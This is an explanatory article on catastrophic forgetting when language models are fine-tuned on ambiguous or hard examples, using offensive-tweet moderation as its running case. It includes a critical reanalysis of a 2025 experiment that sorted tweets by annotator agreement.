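# Catastrophic forgetting after fine-tuning language models on ambiguous examples

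## Fine-tuning, classification and what counts as forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network loses abilities it already had because it is trained on new material. Researchers first described it in the late 1980s, in networks much smaller than today's. It still matters because developers seldom build a language model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing one instead, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One appealing option is to keep only ambiguous examples, those on which human annotators disagree or the model's own predictions waver. Training only on these may make the model worse at clear examples or at unrelated tasks.

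Take a content-moderation classifier, a language model that labels each post on a website as offensive or not.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A developer can use the model as a classifier by writing a prompt that ends where the verdict should go. The simple prompt in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of offensive language that covers insults, discriminatory remarks, profanity and harmful sarcasm, then instructs the model to return only "yes" or "no", then presents the tweet. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, software that always takes the more probable token will classify the tweet as offensive. The weights that produce this "yes", which are the billions of numbers that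 training adjusts, also produce the model's summaries and computer code, and none of them are specific to moderation.

A prompt like this works without further training because the model is usually instruction-tuned, meaning its makers have already trained it on instructions paired with good responses so that it does what a prompt asks. The starting model is the model before any further training, and its zero-shot score is its accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt.

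Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer collects posts together with their correct answers, puts each post into the prompt, and runs an algorithm that nudges the weights so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Papers often speak of instruction fine-tuning when each example consists of an instruction and its answer, as it does here, but the procedure is the same. What the algorithm lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and a correct answer made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ it is

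$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives each correct token after the prompt and the tokens before it. A one-token answer leaves one term in the sum. If annotators called a post offensive and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. Training that lifts the probability to 0.8 brings the loss down to 0.22. A post that the model already gets right with a probability of 0.98 has a loss of only 0.02, so there is hardly anything left to lower.

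Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation in a large model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W_0$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) also stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, which reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights from over 780 gigabytes to under 48.

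Freezing the original weights in LoRA does not by itself protect old abilities, because the fine-tuned model computes with the sum $W_0 + BA$. When Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on mathematical text in *Forgetting in Language Models*, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

### Why developers train on the difficult cases

Labels are expensive, especially from experts. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google's advertising business managed with fewer. A prompted model first sorted a large pool of adverts, for instance into clickbait and harmless ones. The team then found pairs of similar adverts that the model had labelled differently, and sent only those to experts. After training on roughly 250 to 450 of these examples, a model with 3.25 billion weights agreed with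 the experts more closely than it did after training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. Its agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the simpler of two tasks and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the more complex one.

That is a large saving, but the difficulty of the examples does not explain all of it. The experts' labels were also better than the crowd's, and the share of violating adverts in the data rose from about 5% to about 40%. A smaller model, with 1.8 billion weights, gained almost nothing from the same treatment. A more serious problem is that the team scored its models on the curated adverts, which were chosen to be confusable, so the published scores do not show what happened to accuracy on ordinary adverts.

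Developers' second reason is that the starting model can already classify the easy examples. The commercial models that Lu and colleagues tested averaged 88.3% accuracy on tweets where all five annotators agreed, and 57.4% on tweets that split them three to two. Because errors are so much more common on ambiguous tweets, paying someone to label obvious insults seems wasteful.

Those are error rates, but a moderation team also has to care about error counts. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of how annotators differ over offensive tweets, examined a sample from an earlier classification contest and found that most of it was tweets with high agreement, which had probably raised the best systems' scores. Suppose that clear posts make up 80% of a site's traffic. Out of 1,000 posts, a model with the accuracies above would get about 94 clear ones and 85 disputed ones wrong. More than half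 of its mistakes would be on clear posts, and a drop of a few percentage points in accuracy on those could cancel a larger gain on disputed ones.

Another reason for caution is that hard examples, the ones a model tends to get wrong, have a high loss almost by definition. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that earlier work has commonly observed high-loss text to be the main driver of forgetting. If this is right, training only on hard examples is a poor way to limit forgetting.

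### Where the term comes from

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with single-digit sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth.

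French traces the collapse to the networks' use of one shared set of weights for everything they learn, which is also what makes them useful. Changing the weights to fit the twos moves them away from the values that fitted the ones. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget some of the first, but gradually, and "catastrophic" originally marked that contrast. Researchers found that some networks could relearn their old items very quickly, so even a score of zero did not always mean that a network had lost everything. Mixing old items in with the new ones reduced the forgetting. Psychologists called this rehearsal, and it is the forerunner of replay, which means adding earlier or more general data to the new training data so that a model keeps its old abilities.

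Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can fail in the same way. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after the other, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new task.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to a moderation classifier. French also reports a 1993 result by McRae and Hetherington that in highly regular domains, interference disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample of the domain, presumably because new items then resembled old ones. A large language model that already handles clear insults and is then trained on borderline ones seems closer to this situation than to the ones and twos, because the prompt, the two possible answers and much of the vocabulary stay the same. It could still plausibly lose several points, but a total collapse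 would be surprising.

The term "catastrophic forgetting" is now used more loosely. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies it to the loss of general knowledge and reasoning after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, without setting a minimum loss. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tabulates results from earlier studies, including losses of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both losses are much smaller than the drop from 100% to zero that the term was coined to describe.

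Under any of these usages, forgetting is a difference between two scores on one test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, define it as performance on an old test set after later training, minus performance on that set before, averaged over the old tasks. For a single round of fine-tuning this comes down to

$$F = A_{\text{after}}(X) - A_{\text{before}}(X),$$

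where $A$ is accuracy on the test set $X$ and a negative $F$ means that the model has forgotten something. The formula has no term for what a different training set would have achieved. Much of the confusion about ambiguous examples comes from reading one into it.

### Three outcomes and the comparisons that reveal them

Suppose a developer has the budget to label 1,000 posts and fine-tunes a model only on disputed ones. A colleague fine-tunes the same starting model on 1,000 posts drawn at random. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, including three possible outcomes of the disputed-only run.

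| Model | Clear posts | Disputed posts | General-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90 | 58 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned on random posts | 95 | 63 | 65 |
| Disputed posts only: falls below the starting model | 84 | 66 | 65 |
| Disputed posts only: gains less | 92 | 61 | 65 |
| Disputed posts only: loses unrelated abilities | 95 | 64 | 57 |

A drop from 90% to 84% on clear posts is forgetting, and a developer can detect it by comparing the starting model with the fine-tuned one on clear posts alone. Pooling clear and disputed posts can hide the drop. On a test set with equal numbers of each, this model's accuracy rises from 74% to 75%, so the developer concludes that the training worked. But on traffic where 80% of posts are clear, its accuracy falls from 83.6% to 80.4%.

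The model that gains less still beats the starting model on both clear and disputed posts, so it has forgotten nothing that these tests measure. But the developer has spent the money badly, because random posts would have raised accuracy to 95% on clear posts and 63% on disputed ones for the same price. Showing this takes a second fine-tuning run with the same starting model, number of examples and training settings but different posts, because a before-and-after comparison can't reveal it. When a table lists several runs and the disputed-only run comes last, its smaller gain is easy to mistake for forgetting. Lu and colleagues, for example, warn of catastrophic forgetting after training on the most disputed tweets alone, although the model they trained that way stayed above its zero-shot accuracy.

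Moderation scores don't show damage outside the task. The model in the last row looks best by those scores, at 95% and 64%, but its general knowledge has fallen from 65% to 57%. Detecting that drop requires giving both the starting model and the fine-tuned model a test unrelated to moderation. Marek and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model got better at Verilog, but its average on three science and general-knowledge tests fell. Such a loss may not matter if a model only answers "yes" or "no" to posts, but it does if the model also writes replies to users who appeal against a removal.

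A score below the starting model's doesn't show what caused the drop. If the run on random posts had also ended at 57% on general knowledge, the likely cause would be fine-tuning on moderation data of any kind, rather than the ambiguity of the posts. To attribute the drop to the ambiguous examples, a developer has to show that the disputed-only run scores below both the starting model and the matched run on the same test. The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real drop from chance. With 1,000 clear posts and an accuracy near 90%, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a drop from 90% to 88% in a single run could easily be chance.

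## How ambiguous and hard examples are identified

Researchers can identify ambiguous or hard examples by counting annotators' votes, tracking a model's predictions during training, scoring each example with the model before fine-tuning, or comparing the answers of many models. These methods often pick different examples, so a finding about "ambiguous" or "hard" examples depends on how the researchers chose them.

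### Counting annotators' votes

Suppose four out of five annotators call a post offensive. Its hard label is the majority's choice, "offensive". Its soft label also records the minority: 0.8 for "offensive" and 0.2 for "not offensive". If $n_y$ of the $n$ annotators of a text $x$ chose class $y$, the soft label gives that class the share

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{n_y}{n}.$$

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, derive two measures of disagreement from these shares:

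$$D = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x), \qquad H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x).$$

$D$ is the share of annotators who did not pick the most popular class. $H$ is the entropy of the votes, which is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the votes spread evenly. A four-to-one split gives $D = 0.2$ and $H = 0.50$, and a three-to-two split gives $D = 0.4$ and $H = 0.67$. For a yes-or-no question, $D$ and $H$ rank examples in the same order. With three classes, the rankings can differ. Splits of 3–2–0 and 3–1–1 both have $D = 0.4$, but $H$ is 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

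Five votes on a yes-or-no question allow only three agreement levels: unanimous (5–0), mild (4–1) and weak (3–2). These levels only roughly measure how much people agree about a post. If 80% of all possible annotators would call a post offensive, a random panel of five will be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two about a quarter of the time. In about 6% of panels, the majority will call the post inoffensive. Some posts with weak agreement are therefore fairly clear to most people.

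The votes also don't show why annotators disagree. Sometimes they disagree because the text has more than one reading. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied such texts in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, using AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Nine crowdworkers compared "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with the claim that the cat was not hit. Seven answered that the sentence leaves this open, and two saw a contradiction. All nine chose "open" when "I'm afraid" was changed to "I'm worried", and all nine chose "contradiction" when it was changed to "I'm sorry to share that". Across all the ambiguous pairs, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after such rewriting.

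Liu and colleagues picked these pairs because they had several readings, so the figures don't measure how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity. Much of the disagreement about offensive language is probably a matter of taste. Two people can understand a crude joke the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive, and rewording won't resolve their disagreement.

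Vague instructions are another cause of disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students classify political texts, then rewrote the instructions for one of the tasks with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the students on that task, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A moderation team might likewise resolve some of its disputed posts by improving its policy, without any fine-tuning.

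### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure in *Dataset Cartography* that uses the model's behaviour during training instead of votes. Training usually goes through the data several times, and each pass is an epoch. After every epoch $e$, the researchers recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to the label in the dataset, which they call the true label $y_i^*$. Over $E$ epochs, the mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence and their standard deviation is its variability:

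$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\bigr)^2}.$$

A data map plots every example by these two numbers. Here are three invented posts, all with the label "offensive":

| Post | Probability of "offensive" after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
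| Plain insult | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy-to-learn |
| Sarcastic compliment | 0.30, 0.75, 0.40, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.21 | Ambiguous |
| Insult in an obscure code word | 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard-to-learn |

The model classifies the plain insult correctly from the start, is inconsistent on the sarcasm, and misclassifies the code word every time. A friendly greeting mislabelled as "offensive" could produce the same five numbers as the code word, so the map would put both posts in the same place.

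The regions have no fixed borders. To build an ambiguous subset, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples by variability and took the top third. The ranking does not depend on the order of the probabilities. A post whose probability rises steadily from 0.10 through 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.95 has a variability of 0.35, higher than that of the sarcastic compliment, although its probability never fell and the model just learned it late.

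A data map requires a label for every example and a full training run before selection can begin, so it does not reduce annotation work. The map also depends on the model used to make it. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the measures had an average correlation of at least 0.75 across runs with different random starting weights, but an example can change region when the map is made with a different type of model.

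"Ambiguous" here means ambiguous to the model, and people may find the same examples clear. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with the votes of five annotators on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. Low confidence often coincided with disagreement among the annotators, but variability added little information about disagreement beyond what confidence provided. Examples that people disagree on therefore don't necessarily fall in the region called ambiguous.

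### The starting model's loss and uncertainty

A developer who can't do a training run just to select examples can score the posts with the starting model. If the posts are labeled, the score can be the loss, $-\ln P(y^* \mid x)$. Otherwise, it can be the entropy of the model's prediction, calculated like the annotators' entropy but with the model's probabilities in place of the vote shares.

Choosing examples by loss brings in confident mistakes, while choosing by entropy brings in cases near fifty-fifty. Suppose the starting model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.90 for the plain insult, 0.55 for the sarcastic compliment and 0.05 for the code word. The losses are 0.11, 0.60 and 3.00, so the code word is by far the hardest. The entropies are 0.33, 0.69 and 0.20, so the sarcastic compliment ranks first and the code word last, because the model is wrong about the code word but confident.

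Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide which examples to label. In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* by Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), one version trained a model on 500 labelled examples, had the 500 remaining examples the model was most uncertain about labelled, and repeated this until 4,000 were labelled. At first it mostly picked examples that a data map of the whole pool showed to be easy, but it increasingly picked ones that the model hardly ever got right. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) reports that active learning also favoured hard-to-learn examples in visual question answering, where they made up 25–30% of the pool. In both studies, active learning did better than random selection only after the researchers removed the hardest examples.

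Raw loss has another drawback, which is that it takes no account of how common a label is. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, correct for this by fine-tuning two models, $g'$ on the texts with their labels and $g$ on the labels with empty texts. The difficulty of an example then depends on how much the text helped:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

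A low pointwise V-information (PVI) means that an example is hard. Suppose 10% of posts are offensive, so $g$, which doesn't see the text, gives "offensive" a probability of 0.1. If $g'$, which does see the text, gives an offensive post's correct label a probability of 0.5, the PVI is 2.3 bits, because the text raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.5. An inoffensive post for which $g'$ also gives the correct label 0.5 has the same loss but a PVI of −0.85 bits, because the text lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

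### Item response theory

Every model has its own blind spots. Item response theory, which testing agencies use to set and score exams, averages them out by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied its simplest version, the Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

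$$P(r_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If the difficulty is 1, a model with an ability of 3 succeeds 88% of the time and one with an ability of 0 succeeds 27% of the time. An algorithm searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

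Kordi and colleagues took that record from a public leaderboard. It covered six test sets, including grade-school science and mathematics, each answered by between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They divided each set into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. Refitting with a random quarter of the models barely changed the order of the questions, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Newer models left out of the fit also scored lower on the harder bins. More elaborate versions did worse. For example, one that allowed for lucky guesses and for slips by strong models placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

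If every model has answered every question, the Rasch ranking is the same as ranking the questions by the share of models that got them wrong, so a developer can approximate it with a simple count. The data for this is hard to get, though, because nobody has run thousands of models on a private collection of moderation posts.

### How far the measures agree

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with features people would expect to indicate difficulty, such as a question's school grade, experts' ratings, its length or the number of reasoning steps in its solution. Most of the rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in grade-school word problems. Even these did not hold across problem sets, and the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08 in the competition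 problems. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth, and two models, each with at least 70 billion weights, got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm done by dams was in the easiest tenth.

Those questions all have one right answer, and none of the human measures counts how many annotators chose each label. Mickus and colleagues compared annotator disagreement with model measures more directly, using natural language inference examples labeled by 100 annotators each. On examples from SNLI, the entropy of the annotators' labels had a correlation of 0.44 with low data-map confidence for a group of small models, and 0.37 for models with about a billion weights. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.18. The models' own entropy was even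 more weakly correlated with the annotators' entropy on MNLI, at between −0.01 and 0.13. These numbers may understate the link, because the examples came from a collection that leaves out most of the clear cases, and a narrow range of disagreement tends to lower a correlation.

Results from recent language models are more favourable. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models classify texts from 14 political science studies. They measured the models' disagreement as $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two random draws from the models' answers differ, where $p$ is the share of models that answered "yes". In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts the coders agreed about and 0.250 on texts they disagreed about. The gap was nearly the same in the other seven studies.

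Models can agree on an example that divides people, even if they disagree more on such examples on average. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that eight models agreed unanimously on 83.5% of the images tested, which ranged from images people found obvious to ones that divided them completely. Disagreement between models is therefore a reasonable way to find some disputed posts for human review, but developers will miss others if they treat the remaining posts as clear.

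### Mislabelled examples and other passengers

A wrong label makes an easy example look hard, because a model that classifies it correctly gets a high loss. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande and trained again, the flipped examples moved towards low confidence. The researchers then used confidence alone to flag suspicious examples in the original datasets, and two of them relabelled a sample without seeing the old labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples turned out to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI the shares were 76% and 4%. Ethayarajh and colleagues found similar errors among the examples with the lowest PVI. In one SNLI example, a description of a laughing woman is labelled as implying that she is not laughing.

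Selecting the hardest examples concentrates labeling errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts (2%) have wrong labels, and 120 of those 200 are among the 1,000 hardest posts. If a developer trains only on those 1,000 posts, 12% of the training labels are wrong.

How many hard examples are mislabeled or ambiguous depends on the dataset. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest tenth of the grade-school word problems and found only five wrong answers, less than 4%. Snijders and colleagues looked at examples where a model gave the dataset's label an average probability of 0.25 or less. In SNLI and in WANLI, a dataset partly written by a language model, these examples often had wrong labels or no clear answer. Fewer did in ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models, and their difficulty seemed to come from long passages and reasoning about numbers.

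Disputed examples also contain errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 contested examples and explain their choices, then asked them at least a month later whether each explanation made sense. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (15%) had no explanation that the annotator who wrote it still accepted. Low data-map confidence identified these errors poorly. Ranking the labels by it gave an average precision of 22.8 out of 100, compared with 14.7 for a random order and 40.8 for counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label. The data map came from a small model trained on only these 500 examples, so a stronger model might do better. Confidence can pick out errors among clear cases, but this result suggests it has trouble telling errors from defensible minority views.

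Hard subsets can differ from ordinary data in other ways. In the WANLI experiment by Snijders and colleagues, contradictions made up 15% of randomly selected examples but 27% of those selected by entropy. Vocabulary may also differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that in one hate-speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words carried about two thirds of the information that BERT, an older language model, could use to predict the label. Posts that can be labeled correctly from one such word are easy, so a hard subset probably contains fewer of them and more posts in which these words are missing or misleading.

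The ambiguous and hard-to-learn regions of a data map therefore need separate treatment. For a post in the ambiguous region, the probability a model gives the recorded label varies between epochs and is substantial at least some of the time, which is some evidence that the label is right. If the probability stays low after every epoch, either the model lacks information it needs to predict the label or the label is wrong, and a person should check which before anyone trains on the post. In most of their comparisons, Swayamdipta and colleagues also got higher accuracy from ambiguous subsets than from hard-to-learn subsets of the same size. Selecting examples by highest loss mixes the two regions and favours the hard-to-learn one. Selecting by annotator votes can draw on either region, so the tweets that Lu and colleagues chose by annotator agreement and call ambiguous may not be in the ambiguous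 region of a data map.

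## The experiment on offensive tweets sorted by annotator agreement

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning a language model only on disputed tweets. They sorted tweets by how many of five annotators agreed, fine-tuned the same model on each agreement level and on combinations of levels, and scored every version on both clear and disputed tweets. When they published the results in July 2025, they warned of catastrophic forgetting, but their accuracies show a smaller gain instead.

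### The tweets

The tweets come from MD-Agreement, a dataset of 10,753 English tweets introduced in *Agreeing to Disagree*. They date from January to November 2020 and concern Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Because a random sample would have consisted mostly of clear cases, the researchers ran five BERT-based classifiers on 400,000 tweets and selected equal numbers with 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits among the classifiers' predictions.

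Five crowdworkers from the United States labelled each of these tweets as offensive or not. Every batch of five tweets included one that three linguists had labelled identically, to catch careless work. The dataset's creators discarded a worker's labels for a batch if the worker got that tweet wrong, and discarded all the labels of any worker who got fewer than 70% of such tweets right.

The crowdworkers were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. The dataset's creators estimate that crowdworkers would be unanimous on 69% of the original 400,000 tweets and split three to two on only 12%. An overall score on MD-Agreement therefore gives the most disputed tweets more than twice the weight they would have in ordinary Twitter traffic.

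Most of the disagreement among annotators seems genuine. For example, one tweet proposed setting fire to Fox News "(metaphorically)", and three annotators found it inoffensive while two did not. Lu and colleagues cite a later manual review of 2,570 tweets with at least one dissenting vote, which found annotation errors in only 12. Another 334 lacked the context needed to understand them. Wrong labels, which are common in many hard subsets, are therefore less of a worry here, although five different annotators could easily have reversed a three-to-two majority.

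### Training on one agreement level

Lu and colleagues set aside 6,592 tweets for training. The smallest group, tweets with weak agreement, had 1,884, so they drew 1,800 from each agreement level. They used QLoRA to fine-tune the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, with the same prompt as in their zero-shot tests. Training ran for up to 15 epochs with early stopping, and they kept the version that scored best on a separate development set. They report repeating every run with five random seeds and averaging the results.

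The test set has 3,057 tweets, of which 1,292 have unanimous agreement, 909 mild agreement and 856 weak agreement. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match the majority label.

| Training tweets | All test tweets | Unanimous | Mild | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 70.92 | 85.22 | 66.45 | 54.09 |
| Unanimous only | 75.79 | 89.01 | 73.60 | 58.18 |
| Mild only | 77.04 | 90.40 | 74.81 | 59.70 |
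| Weak only | 73.99 | 86.53 | 70.74 | 56.31 |

All three training sets improved the model. In every column, tweets with mild agreement helped most and tweets with weak agreement helped least. The model trained on weak-agreement tweets did worst of the three even when tested on weak-agreement tweets.

### The warning about forgetting

Lu and colleagues write that "relying solely on these challenging samples for fine-tuning may risk catastrophic forgetting" and so impair overall performance. They say fine-tuning on tweets with mild annotator agreement worked well because those tweets are hard enough for the model to learn from, but not so hard that they cause forgetting.

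The table does not support this, because the model trained on tweets with weak agreement beat the starting model at every level of agreement. It correctly classified 17 more unanimous tweets, 39 more with mild agreement and 19 more with weak agreement. The developer does miss a larger improvement, since training on unanimous tweets would have added another 1.8 points overall, and training on tweets with mild agreement another 3.1.

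The conclusion is the same for a more typical stream of tweets. If the agreement levels had the shares estimated for MD-Agreement's original 400,000 tweets, and accuracy within each level stayed the same, the starting model would be right 77.8% of the time. Training on tweets with weak agreement would raise that to 79.8%, unanimous agreement to 82.2% and mild agreement to 83.6%.

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ tweets is

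$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.8 points for the whole test set and between 1 and 1.7 points for a single level. For the difference between two models on the whole set it is about 1.1 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to misclassify the same tweets, as they probably do. The 3.1 points between mild and weak agreement are hard to put down to the choice of test tweets. The 1.8 points between unanimous and weak agreement could be chance.

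The same caution applies to the claim that nothing was forgotten. The 1.3-point gain on unanimous tweets is compatible with a true change anywhere from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 4. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse on clear cases, but not a slight loss.

Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty, and Lu and colleagues do not report how much their five runs differed. Their accuracies for single agreement levels are also odd, because each corresponds to a whole number of tweets (86.53% of 1,292 is 1,118, for instance). An average over five runs would usually give a fraction, such as 1,118.4. Only about one in five would be whole by chance, but all 21 of the fine-tuned Llama scores are. The scores by level may therefore come from single runs, or from a majority vote among the five. They are also slightly inconsistent with the overall scores. For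 the model trained on weak agreement, they imply an overall accuracy of 73.4% rather than 73.99%, which would reduce its gain over the starting model from 3.1 points to 2.5.

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size from Alibaba, using the same training tweets. Its overall accuracy was 80.18% after training on tweets with unanimous agreement, 80.41% with mild agreement and 80.08% with weak agreement. The largest gap is 0.33 points, or about ten tweets out of 3,057. All three scores are about nine points above Qwen's zero-shot accuracy of 71.10% on the full collection. If training on tweets with weak agreement made models forget, or taught them much less, Qwen's accuracy should have shown some sign of it.

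### What real forgetting looked like with BERT

The 2021 study included an earlier version of this experiment on BERT, with 900 tweets per agreement level, half of them offensive. It scored the classifiers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed offensive tweets and false alarms. Training on tweets with weak agreement gave an F1 of 0.639, well below the 0.746 from unanimous tweets and the 0.734 from those with mild agreement. But plain BERT can't do the task before training, so these scores don't measure forgetting.

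In a variant in the same study, the researchers first trained BERT on a large older collection of abusive tweets, which gave an F1 of 0.667 on the new topics. Further fine-tuning on 900 weak-agreement tweets raised the score to 0.683, while 900 unanimous tweets raised it to 0.757. Llama later showed the same pattern, improving less than it could have.

When the researchers replaced the labels of the weak-agreement tweets with random ones, the score fell to 0.576. This is forgetting by any definition, because further training destroyed part of an ability the classifier already had. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so wrong labels did much more damage than difficult tweets, and the majority vote on a three-to-two tweet evidently carries some information.

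With real labels, the result closest to forgetting came when the researchers trained on two of the topics and tested on the third. The classifier already trained on the older collection fell from 0.667 to 0.658 after training on 600 weak-agreement tweets. That drop is too small to prove much, but it suggests that the risk of forgetting is higher when new posts differ in topic from the training posts.

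### A safeguard in the design

Lu and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on the development set, which may have hidden some forgetting. The development set has 1,103 tweets, of which 464 are unanimous, 317 mild and 322 weak. If the model trained on weak agreement had improved for three epochs and then begun to lose accuracy on clear tweets, its development score would have dropped, and the researchers would have kept the version from the third epoch.

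This is good practice, and developers should do the same. But it means the experiment tested training on disputed tweets together with a validation set full of clear ones. A developer who has labelled only disputed posts might validate on disputed posts too, and so lack this protection. Scores after each epoch would show whether the protection mattered, but the paper gives only final scores.

It is also unclear why Llama gained less from training on tweets with weak annotator agreement. The cause could be the absence of clear cases, the less reliable majority labels on these tweets, or the different shares of offensive tweets in random draws from the three agreement levels. The experiment's design does not separate these explanations.

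### Whether mixing levels helped

Lu and colleagues also trained models on pairs of levels and on all three together, and these did much better. The last column gives Qwen's overall accuracy on the same training sets.

| Training tweets | Llama, all | Llama, unanimous | Llama, mild | Llama, weak | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and mild | 80.27 | 93.34 | 78.33 | 60.86 | 82.30 |
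| Unanimous and weak | 79.29 | 92.49 | 78.11 | 60.16 | 82.17 |
| Mild and weak | 82.53 | 95.20 | 83.94 | 61.80 | 81.88 |
| All three | 84.23 | 95.98 | 85.81 | 64.37 | 83.91 |

After fine-tuning on tweets from all three agreement levels, Llama gained 13.3 points over its zero-shot accuracy, more than four times its gain from weak-agreement tweets alone. It was also slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, with worked examples in its prompt. These results suggest that disputed tweets may be safe to train on when mixed with clear ones.

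However, the mixtures almost certainly contain more tweets than the single levels. Lu and colleagues do not state the mixtures' sizes, but they credit the three-level result to "a larger sample size" and write that the three pairs use equal amounts of data. They also follow the design of the 2021 study, where two levels together had twice as many tweets as one level, and all three had triple. By that rule, each pair would have 3,600 tweets and the full mixture 5,400. More tweets also mean more training steps, since an epoch over 5,400 tweets has three times as many weight updates as one over 1,800.

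Qwen's scores are about what one would expect if only the size of the training set mattered. It averaged 80.2% after training on one level of agreement, 82.1% on two and 83.9% on three, and the choice of levels made almost no difference at a given size. Llama's scores also fit this explanation, though less closely. It trailed Qwen by three to six points after training on one level but was slightly ahead after training on all three. This would make sense if 1,800 tweets, or the number of updates they allow, were too few for Llama.

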